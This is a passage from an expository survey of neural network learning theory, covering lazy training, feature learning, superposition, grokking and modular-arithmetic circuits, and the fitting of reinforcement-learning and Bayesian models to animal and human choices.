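A network's **features** are the patterns in the data that its internal units respond to. In a very wide network, they barely change during training, because small shifts in many units add up to a significant change in the output. Jacot and colleagues divide the sum of a layer's contributions by the square root of its width, which is 100 for a layer of 10,000 units. If the outgoing weights are about 1, the output can rise by 1 when every unit's value shifts by 0.01 in the helpful direction, since 10,000 × 0.01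 ÷ 100 = 1. The required shift is smaller in wider layers. Each unit therefore responds to almost the same random pattern after training as before, and the network learns by combining the features it started with.

Experiments agreed with the theorem. After 200 training steps, the kernel of a network with 10,000 units per layer had hardly changed, while the kernel of a network with 500 had visibly grown. It remained unclear whether the networks people use in practice are close to this limit.

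### Lazy training and the cost of fixed features

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term **lazy training** for cases where a network behaves like its straight-line approximation throughout training. They show that almost any model, not only a wide one, becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and the researcher multiplies that output by a large number, because tiny changes in the parameters are then enough to fit the data.

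This let them make the same design more or less lazy and measure the effect. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and two widened versions of common image-recognition networks:

| Network | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy training | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
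| ResNet, lazy training | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Fixed features explain only part of the gaps of 28 and 34 percentage points. The lazy networks did badly even on the pictures they trained on, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to components of the error that shrink extremely slowly. A linearised network that another group had designed to avoid this problem reached 77.4% accuracy, and two methods that use other kinds of fixed features reached 82.3% and 84.2%. All three were trained without the altered copies of pictures that networks usually also receive, so the comparison is not exact. The results still suggest that well-chosen fixed features recover much of the loss, though none of these methods matched the ordinary networks.

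The theorem about infinite width remains true, but it does not provide the explanation it seemed to offer for the success of neural networks. Chizat and colleagues concluded that the networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit. The approximation made training solvable by removing feature learning, which was a large part of what researchers wanted to explain.

### Theories that keep feature learning

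Theorists have since looked for simplifications that let the features change. One keeps the layers very wide but divides the units' contributions by the width instead of its square root. In the layer of 10,000 units, each unit then has to shift by 1, not 0.01, to raise the output by 1. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes a theory of infinitely wide networks in which adjusting one number moves the network smoothly from lazy training to feature learning.

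Such theories follow the whole course of training but are harder to interpret, because they describe the features through a set of equations that must all hold at once and do not directly give the features that the network learns. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) narrows the question to get an explicit answer. It returns to linear networks and calculates exactly how similar each layer makes any two inputs, before and after a single training step.

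Another approach studies networks that start with very small weights and learn in steps. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) approximates the training of two-layer networks as two alternating phases. While the loss is on a plateau, inactive units slowly turn towards a useful feature. Then one becomes active and grows quickly, and the loss drops as the active units adjust. For one simple class of linear networks, the paper proves that this description becomes exact as the starting weights shrink to zero.

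These theories are still much less complete than the lazy one. According to *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026), the lazy regime has a full account of training, generalisation and uncertainty, while feature learning has "no comparable toolkit". Engineers also still use some methods by default, such as pulling weights towards zero during training, although the justification for them in lazy networks does not apply to the networks engineers train.

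Theorists therefore still prove results in the lazy regime and use experiments to see what happens outside it. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) does this for two networks that train together, one depending on the other. Its theorems assume lazy training, but in its experiment both networks had their lowest errors on new data when they started from small weights and learned features.

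A network can also change regimes during training. Some networks memorise their training examples long before they do well on new ones. Like several recent accounts, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats this delay as a late move from lazy training to feature learning. If so, a lazy approximation could describe early training well but miss the most important part, when the network starts to do well on new examples.

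### Relaxing one assumption at a time

A solvable model contains some assumptions that only make the mathematics easier and others that produce the result. To tell them apart, a researcher can relax each one separately and see whether the result survives, which is robustness analysis applied to a single model. For the two-weight network this takes only a calculation. The table shows when the network has half learned each association:

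| Setting | Strength 3 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, equal weights, u starts at 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| The same, but u starts at 0.000001 | 2.49 | 6.91 |
| Three layers, equal weights, u starts at 0.001 | 3.14 | 9.14 |
| One layer, w starts at 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two layers, a starts at 0 and b at 10 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The three-layer row uses the general equation that Saxe and colleagues derived in 2013, which for D layers with equal weights is

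$$\frac{du}{dt} = D\,u^{\,2-2/D}\,(s-u)$$

The stages need both depth and small starting weights. Starting with smaller weights or adding a third layer makes the stages longer without changing their order. Removing the second layer eliminates them. The last change in the table also eliminates them, because it keeps both layers but starts with large weights. In that case a² + b² starts at 100 and ends at no more than 100.2, so the network is lazy.

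Saxe and colleagues use small random weights to represent a learner with no knowledge, and describe the gradual separation of categories as an inevitable consequence of deep learning on hierarchical data. But a network with a = 0 and b = 10 also outputs zero for every input, so it represents just as little knowledge, and it learns without stages. Whether the explanation applies to children therefore depends partly on what an infant's brain is like before learning, which we cannot determine from the model's behaviour.

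Nonlinear networks are harder to analyze because the exact solution no longer exists. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) studied several kinds of network, including ones with ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and leave positive sums unchanged. All of them learned in stages when their starting weights were suitably small. During the first plateau, a network with many units computes a function that a network with one unit could compute, and during the next plateau it computes a function that requires two units. The larger network slows down at these points because its loss has zero slope at the best solution for a smaller network.

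The cause of the stages differs between networks, however. In linear networks, the stages are separate because the modes in the data have different strengths. In a simplified form of attention, the operation by which transformers draw on earlier tokens, they are separate because some units happen to start with larger weights. On this account, making all the modes equally strong would remove the stages from a linear network but not from the attention network.

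For ReLU networks with many layers, the known results cover less of training. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analysed how such a network leaves its first plateau. Along the fastest way out, the strongest mode of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, so at least twice as strong in layer 16. The network thus begins with something simple, as the linear model predicts, but the result does not cover later plateaus.

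An assumption can also affect one part of a result but not another. In the table, the starting value changes how long the stages last but not their order. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose a similar division for large language models, whose loss falls in a regular way as developers make them bigger and train them longer. They argue that general features of the design determine the shape of this decline, including the fact that one part of the loss halves when training lasts eight times as long, and that the details of the data affect only the size of each part. Many other theorists think the shape depends on the data too, so they disagree with Liu and Gore about which details a model of this decline can leave out.

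Some evidence suggests that large language models also learn in a regular order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training and tested them on 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word or putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. They usually learned combined tasks after their parts. The similarity disappeared when the researchers measured when each model reached a given share of its own best score. Even a common order would not show that the models learn by the mechanism in the deep linear network, since a lazy network also learns some components of a task before others.

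## Training a small network and working out what it computes

Even when theorists cannot solve a network's training exactly, they can train it and study the final parameters to work out what it computes. Researchers call this **mechanistic interpretability**.

Researchers usually start with a task whose correct answer they already know, such as a kind of arithmetic, and train the smallest network that still shows the behaviour of interest. They then propose an algorithm, a definite series of steps, that the network might follow. They test the proposal by **ablation**, which means removing parts of the network. If the proposal is right, removing the parts that the algorithm needs should ruin the network's performance, and removing everything else should do little harm.

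### More features than dimensions

Many individual units in large networks respond to several unrelated things, which makes the units hard to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) investigated one possible reason. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the colour red or a mention of a particular person. A network might represent each feature as a direction in the space of its units' values and use more directions than it has units, which is called **superposition**. The directions cannot then all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another.

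Nobody has a list of the true features in a large model, so Elhage and colleagues made up their own. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

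Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and the entries of WᵀW measure how much any two directions overlap. The biases b are adjustable numbers added to each output, and ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. The loss multiplies the squared error for each feature by a number that represents the feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the most important features, as many as there are numbers in h. Elhage and colleagues explain this with the equations that Saxe and colleagues derived for deep linear networks. In a linear network, the interference from an extra feature always increases the loss by at least as much as representing the feature reduces it.

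With the ReLU, the number of features the network represents depends on how sparse they are. In one experiment, the network had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When every feature was always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features as two pairs, with the directions in each pair pointing opposite ways. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

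### The pentagon worked through

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, their overlap is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Suppose that only the first feature is active, with value 1. Before the ReLU, the five outputs are

$$1, \quad 0.31, \quad -0.81, \quad -0.81, \quad 0.31$$

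The ReLU sets the two negative errors to zero without changing the correct output, which leaves the neighbours at 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would bring them to zero too, but it would cut the correct output from 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening the directions. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the outputs are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. However, smaller values then come out too low. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.28.

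The next table compares the possible arrangements when exactly one of five equally important features is active. It gives the squared error, averaged over the five features and over all values between 0 and 1:

| Arrangement | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three dropped | 0.200 |
| Two opposite pairs, one feature dropped | 0.067 |
| Pentagon, length 1, no bias | 0.064 |
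| Pentagon, length 1.20, bias −0.45 | 0.032 |

The pentagon works badly when several features are active together. If two features that are not neighbours both have the value 1, the last arrangement outputs 0 for both of them and 0.45 for the inactive feature between them. Superposition therefore helps only if features are rarely active together. Among inputs with any active feature, the share with exactly one is 80% at 90% sparsity and 61% at 80% sparsity.

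Elhage and colleagues also studied a smaller case, with two features and one dimension. The network can store just one feature or store both in opposite directions, and an exact formula gives the loss for each option. Trained networks switched abruptly between the options, much as the formulas predict. In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, features formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons as well as opposite pairs.

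This is a possible explanation of why some units respond to unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of the neat geometry occurred only in their toy model, whose features were mostly independent and equally common. They thought it was very unclear which results would generalise to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a large model stores features in superposition, a second network might be able to separate them. A **sparse autoencoder** turns the values of a model's units into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original values from that list. Its loss penalises rebuilding errors and activity in the long list. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used one that expands 4,096 values from the language model Llama 3.1 8B into 65,536.

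The best-known result comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts how Anthropic's researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, rather than just being active when the bridge comes up.

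Sparse autoencoders are now standard tools, but they do not give a definitive list of features. Two trained on the same data from different random starting weights find different features, although each set as a whole covers much the same space. Suresh and colleagues therefore count the active features, which does not require any individual feature to be meaningful. In a small language model trained on text without typing errors, putting an error into every word raised the count by nearly 30%.

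### Grokking

The superposition experiments show how a network might store information. Researchers often use arithmetic to study how a network computes with that information, because they know every correct answer. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of such operations. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and has to infer the missing entries from the others.

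In the most striking example from Power and colleagues, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Its accuracy on the training examples was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the held-out examples barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to 1,000,000 steps to become almost perfect. They named this delayed jump from memorising to generalising **grokking**. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

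The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When the network learned to combine permutations (rearrangements) of five objects from 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, the accuracies on training and held-out examples tended to rise together. *Omnigrok* (2022) looked for the delay beyond arithmetic and reports it for images, film reviews and molecules, but it was weaker and appeared only in a somewhat unusual set-up. Small tables therefore make the delay easy to study but exaggerate its size in other settings.

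### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it generalised to the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The network in effect treats each number as a rotation around a circle and adds the rotations.

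On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 7 and 8, the algorithm first turns them into angles of 210 and 240 degrees and stores the cosine and sine of each. It then combines these four numbers to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

The results here are 0 and 1, which correspond to an angle of 90 degrees, the position of 3. This is correct because the total of 450 degrees is one full turn plus 90. Finally, the algorithm scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the total. The score is 1 for 3 o'clock, 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock, and −1 for 9 o'clock.

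With 113 numbers on the circle, a single hand of this kind hardly separates the right answer from its neighbours, which score 0.998. The network solves this by using several circles at once. On a circle of frequency k, each step from one number to the next turns the hand by k/113 of a full turn. The total score for an answer c is then

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

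where αₖ is the weight of each frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the neighbours of the right answer score only 0.71, but a number eight places away scores 0.998, because eight steps of this size come to almost exactly one full turn. The other frequencies have their near-misses in different places. If all five have weight 1, the right answer scores 5, its neighbours −2.0, the number eight places away 1.4, and no wrong answer more than 2.6.

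Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. In 433 of the 512 units in the layer after attention, a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in the unit's value. The formula for the score explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

The researchers then used ablations to test whether the network relied on the waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except those five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The researchers also removed the ten directions in the unit values that carry the five cosines and five sines of the sum. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

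### What happens during the delay

Knowing the final algorithm let Nanda and colleagues look for it earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from the outputs at each stage and measured the loss on the training examples. This loss fell during the first 1,400 passes, because the network was memorising and did not use the circles. It rose over the next 8,000, which means the network was gradually forming the generalising mechanism and coming to depend on the circles, although its accuracy on held-out sums stayed low. That accuracy jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost its memorised answers.

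They attribute much of this to weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. The circular algorithm needs smaller weights than a list of memorised sums, so weight decay favours it once both give correct answers on the training examples. With less weight decay their networks took much longer to generalise, and with neither weight decay nor a similar method they never did. But weight decay can't be necessary in every case, because Power and colleagues trained their network for division without it.

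### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues found similar results for other numbers of layers and other prime moduli. But a seemingly minor change can lead a network to learn a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so it always weighted the earlier tokens equally. Both learned addition modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary transformer used the algorithm just described, called the clock in the paper, while the constant-attention transformer used a different one, called the pizza.

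The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of half past seven, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction. Both sums equal 3, and the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3 lies on the line through these two midpoints. To find the sum, the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is nearest to, which is like finding the right slice of a pizza. This requires absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. The clock algorithm has to multiply numbers that depend on the two inputs, which ordinary attention makes possible.

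The two algorithms also make different predictions:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here w is the angle of one step, and the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If two numbers lie opposite each other, as 1 and 7 do, their midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about the sum. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause problems.

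Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with constant attention. When they left it only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. The ordinary transformer got every sum right with three circles. For each of the three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's outputs, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

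The researchers then made networks between these two designs by varying the strength of attention. The algorithm the networks learned switched sharply from one to the other as attention strength and network width changed. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza at once, and others used non-circular arrangements. A detailed account of one trained network therefore describes one possible solution, even when every network gets every sum right.

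### Conflicting accounts of permutations

Two teams disagreed about what seemed to be the same solution to a task involving permutations, or rearrangements. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to work out the result of performing two rearrangements of five objects in sequence. There are 120 such rearrangements, and the order in which they are performed matters.

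Chughtai and colleagues proposed a generalisation of the clock. Mathematicians can represent each permutation g by a matrix ρ(g), a square table of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. According to the proposal, the network stores the matrices of a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

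The trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. With a suitable set of matrices, the product is the identity only for the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method is the clock algorithm.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs, and keeping only this part reduced the loss on held-out examples by 70%. Networks trained from different starting weights used different sets and learned them in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share general principles, but that researchers can't infer the details of one network from those of another.

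Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and concluded instead that the network never multiplies matrices. They found that most units took only a few distinct values, each shared by a set of permutations called a **coset**. One coset, for example, contains all the permutations that put a particular object in a particular place. In a typical unit, the first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and so does the second. The two contributions add up to zero if and only if the combined permutation puts a certain object in a certain place. Knowing whether this happens for each of the 25 pairs of object and place is enough to identify the combined permutation.

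Stander and colleagues also checked their account by altering the network, and they needed a lot of work to understand why the two interpretations differed. They concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about such interpretations, even for a task this simple. This is partly because an ablation can show which information a network needs without showing how the network combines it. For example, removing the directions that encode the matrices would damage both proposed algorithms.

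Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) looked for an account that covers both in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, believe that this work reconciled the two accounts, and their own results also suggest that the two original teams described the same structure. Jeong and colleagues used only the symmetry of the task to calculate which 16 of the 120 possible dimensions a network should end up using. Two sets of dimensions were equally good candidates, and all 20 of their ordinary training runs moved towards the one that matches the coset account. Chughtai and colleagues had found 17 dimensions in their network, 16 for one set of matrices and one that records only whether a permutation is odd or even.

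Jeong and colleagues also used this calculation to test directly what causes the delay. In ordinary training, the network memorised its examples by about step 390 and generalised at a median of step 64,050. When they confined it to the 16 calculated dimensions from the start, it generalised at step 150, before it had learned all its training examples. A network confined to 16 random dimensions never learned the task. When the researchers removed the useful dimensions and left only the odd-or-even information, the network could get at most about one pair in 60 right. It got 149 of 8,640 held-out pairs right in each of the ten runs, which is the number that follows from how the table was divided.

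The researchers also paused ordinary runs at step 5,000 and rotated the network's stored values towards the calculated dimensions. The network then generalised 2.4 times sooner, compared with only 1.1 times sooner after an equally large rotation towards random dimensions. The delay in these tasks is therefore largely the time the network takes to find the right dimensions, and weight decay affects how quickly it finds them. The method works only for tasks whose symmetry is visible in the inputs, so nobody can use it to calculate the dimensions for ordinary text or photographs.

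### One abstract algorithm

An algorithm can also look complicated because the researcher describes it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime use only a few frequencies, as networks trained on addition do, if the numbers are arranged as successive powers of one number. Modulo 11, for example, every number except zero is a power of 2. Since 8 is 2³ and 5 is 2⁴, their product is 2⁷, which is 7, so multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. Researchers had looked for waves across the numbers in their ordinary order. The networks then seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition.

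In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) also propose that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. On the 12-hour clock, a wave that repeats every three hours gives the remainder after division by 3, and one that repeats every four hours gives the remainder after division by 4. The sum 7 + 8 = 15 has remainders 0 and 3, and the only hour with both is 3 o'clock.

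A prime such as 113 has no factors except 1 and itself, so no wave divides the numbers exactly. Each wave can still narrow the answer to a set of numbers where the wave has similar values, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Several waves together identify the right answer. The clock and the pizza compute these waves differently but combine them in the same way.

The proposal predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that it picks m frequencies at random for addition modulo n, and that every wrong answer should score lower than the right one by at least a fraction δ of the maximum. This happens with probability at least ρ if

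$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

Six frequencies are enough for a gap of 10% and a probability of 90% when n is 113, and eight are enough when n is 1,130. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers and found that the number of frequencies did grow with the logarithm of n, except in the simplest design. That design had one layer and no learned representation of the inputs, and it used all the available frequencies.

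Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm depends on what the researcher wants to predict. The description they share is enough to predict the number of frequencies. Predicting where a particular network will fail requires the more detailed account, which shows that the pizza does poorly with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

Even the number of frequencies can change after a network has learned the task. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained transformers on addition modulo 53 and continued training long after they generalised. The part of the network that did the addition grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. Weight decay caused this growth, although it seems to favour simplicity. It penalises the squares of the weights, so replacing one weight of 1 with four weights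 of ¼ reduces the total penalty from 1 to ¼. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after generalisation, the growth largely stopped.

This redundancy makes ablations harder to interpret. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number Schiffman had to remove to make the network fail rose sharply. A researcher who removes one frequency from such a network and sees no harm cannot conclude that the network does not use it, because the other frequencies may make up for the loss.

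### Adding numbers stored in variables

Real problems usually combine several operations, and a mechanism found by studying one operation alone might not appear in a network that has to perform several. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) tested this in *Assign and Add* by giving a two-layer transformer sums modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers. For example, if the input sets b to 17 and the sum is b + 19, the answer is 36.

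The training data left out about 30% of all pairs of numbers, in every form. If it left out 1 + 3, for example, it also left out c + 3 with c set to 1. Some letters never appeared first in a sum during training, and others never appeared second. The network still reached 99.4% accuracy in tests on the missing pairs and 99.6% in tests with letters in new positions.

Exoo and colleagues then traced how the network did this. The first layer passes the letter in each assignment to the number after it, and passes the two items in the sum to the final position of the input. The second layer passes that position the numbers whose letters match those in the sum. The units after that layer add the numbers using waves like those in the earlier networks. These units receive almost the same values whether the sum contained letters or numbers.

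To test this explanation, the researchers isolated the part of the network that does addition and fed it pairs of numbers, bypassing the steps that look up the letters. It added 99.94% of all pairs correctly. The network generalised to new combinations by learning one mechanism for looking up values and another for adding them, and using the same addition mechanism for both kinds of input. The researchers traced these steps in a single training run, and the result does not show how large language models add.

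The network could add plain numbers almost perfectly while it was still learning to look up letters. It also needed examples that combined the two skills, and it reliably added two letters only when such sums were at least about a fifth as common in training as sums of two plain numbers.

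## Fitting small models to the choices of people and animals

A researcher who trains a network to add can then trace what each unit does. With a monkey or a person, the researcher usually has only a record of choices and rewards and has to infer the rule behind the choices. The standard method is to write down a candidate rule, use it to predict every choice in the record, and score the predictions.

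### A learner with two parameters

One of the simplest candidate rules comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, apply it to a choice between slot machines. The learner keeps a value Q for each option, which is the reward it expects from that option. After it chooses option k and receives a reward r of 1 or 0, it corrects the value of that option:

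$$Q_k \leftarrow Q_k + \alpha\,(r - Q_k)$$

The difference between r and Q is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of this error the learner corrects at once. A second equation turns the values into a probability of choosing option 1 over option 2:

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (Q_1 - Q_2)}}$$

The number β is the choice sensitivity. When β is zero, the learner chooses at random, and when β is very high, it almost always takes the option with the higher value.

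Suppose that α is 0.5, β is 2.5 and both values start at 0.5. The learner chooses option 1 three times and receives rewards of 1, 1 and 0:

| Trial | Reward | New value of option 1 | Chance of choosing it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4375 | 0.46 |

The first reward is 0.5 more than the learner expected, so the value rises by half of that. The second reward is less surprising and adds only 0.125. The third trial gives no reward, which halves the value. Option 1 is now worth less than option 2, which is still 0.5 because the learner has not tried it. The two values are state variables, while α and β are parameters.

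### Fitting the parameters

The researcher does not know an animal's α and β in advance. **Fitting** means searching for the parameters that give the recorded choices the lowest negative log-likelihood. Suppose an animal made the three choices above, received the same rewards and then switched to option 2. With β fixed at 2.5, three possible learning rates compare as follows:

| Learning rate | Probability given to each of the four choices | Average negative log-likelihood |
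|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50, 0.53, 0.56, 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.65, 0.72, 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.36 |

A model that always gives both options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. The best of the three learning rates is 1, which describes a learner that remembers only the latest outcome of each option. Raising β as well would bring the loss on the last three choices arbitrarily close to zero. But four choices are far too few to show that the animal learns this way, and the parameters may have been fitted to chance.

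Wilson and Collins give an extreme case, a model with one parameter for every choice, which simply records what the person chose. It fits perfectly and predicts nothing about other choices. Researchers therefore fit the parameters on some trials and calculate the loss on held-out ones. Where they cannot split the data, they often use a penalty for extra parameters instead, such as the Bayesian information criterion:

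$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\,LL + k \ln T$$

Here LL is the log-likelihood of all the choices, k is the number of parameters and T is the number of trials. Researchers prefer the model with the lowest BIC. With 1,000 trials, an extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 3.5.

### When a good fit is weak evidence

Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that psychologists put too much trust in good fits. A good fit supports a theory only if there were plausible results that the theory could not have matched. Readers therefore need to know which results the theory rules out, how much the data vary by chance, and what other results were plausible.

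Testing on held-out trials only partly answers this objection. It reveals when a model has memorised chance patterns. But a flexible enough model could learn to predict, with equal accuracy, an animal that repeats rewarded choices or one that avoids them. Predicting either animal's choices does not explain why the animal makes them.

Researchers can check how far to trust a fit by first testing the whole procedure on choices simulated from a known model. Wilson and Collins simulated five models on 1,000 trials with two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The models were random choice, repeating a choice after a reward and switching after a failure, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a habit of repeating earlier choices, and a combination of the last two. They then fitted all five models to each set of choices and used the BIC to select the best one.

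When the simulated choices were noisy, the BIC selected the combined model for only 30% of the data sets that model had produced. It selected random choice for every data set produced by random choice, but also for many produced by other models. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the selected model produced the data is only 54% when the BIC selects random choice, but 97% when it selects the combined model. With less noise, the BIC distinguished the models much better.

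The same kind of test shows which parameter estimates a researcher can trust. When Wilson and Collins fitted the Rescorla-Wagner model to its own simulated choices, they recovered β well only between about 1 and 10. Above that range, the learner already takes the better option almost every time, so increasing β further hardly changes its choices. Leaving a minor habit out of the fitted model can also distort the estimates of other parameters. When the simulated learner preferred the left-hand machine and the fitted model had no term for that preference, the estimates of both α and β became worse.

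A model can win a fair comparison and still be wrong, because predicting a subject's next choice from its real history is easier than generating realistic behaviour from scratch. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Palminteri and colleagues in which the better option changes partway through. A model that only repeats earlier choices fitted the data better than one that responds to rewards, because the simulated subject often repeated its choices. But the repeating model ignores rewards, so when run on its own, it could not switch to the new better option.

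### Building structure in or letting it develop

The Rescorla-Wagner rule contains no description of the task. A **structured probabilistic model** starts with one. It lists hypotheses h about the world, gives each a prior probability P(h), and revises these probabilities in the light of data d by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

In the monkeys' task from the study by Li, Benna and Mattar, the better option paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. A Bayesian learner can therefore use two hypotheses, that option 1 is better and that option 2 is better. If it starts at 50% for each and ignores the possibility that the options have just swapped, rewards of 1, 1 and 0 on option 1 take the probability that option 1 is better to 0.70, 0.84 and back to 0.70. After the third trial, this learner still favours option 1, while the Rescorla-Wagner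 learner leans towards option 2. For the Bayesian learner, a failure on option 1 is as informative as a reward on option 2, because each has a 30% chance of occurring if option 1 is better and a 70% chance if it is worse.

In 2010 two groups of cognitive scientists published companion articles on whether to model the mind in this way. In *Probabilistic models of cognition*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) recommended starting with the problem the mind has to solve and the ideal solution, and asking later how the brain approximates it. This lets researchers try out different forms of knowledge. In one experiment, people learned that horses, cows and dolphins have some property and judged whether all mammals have it. A model that arranges animals in a family tree predicted their answers better than one that places them in a two-dimensional space, but the spatial model did better when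 the question was about objects found near American cities. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that people use different kinds of structure for different subjects, and objected that neural networks commit the researcher to a single kind.

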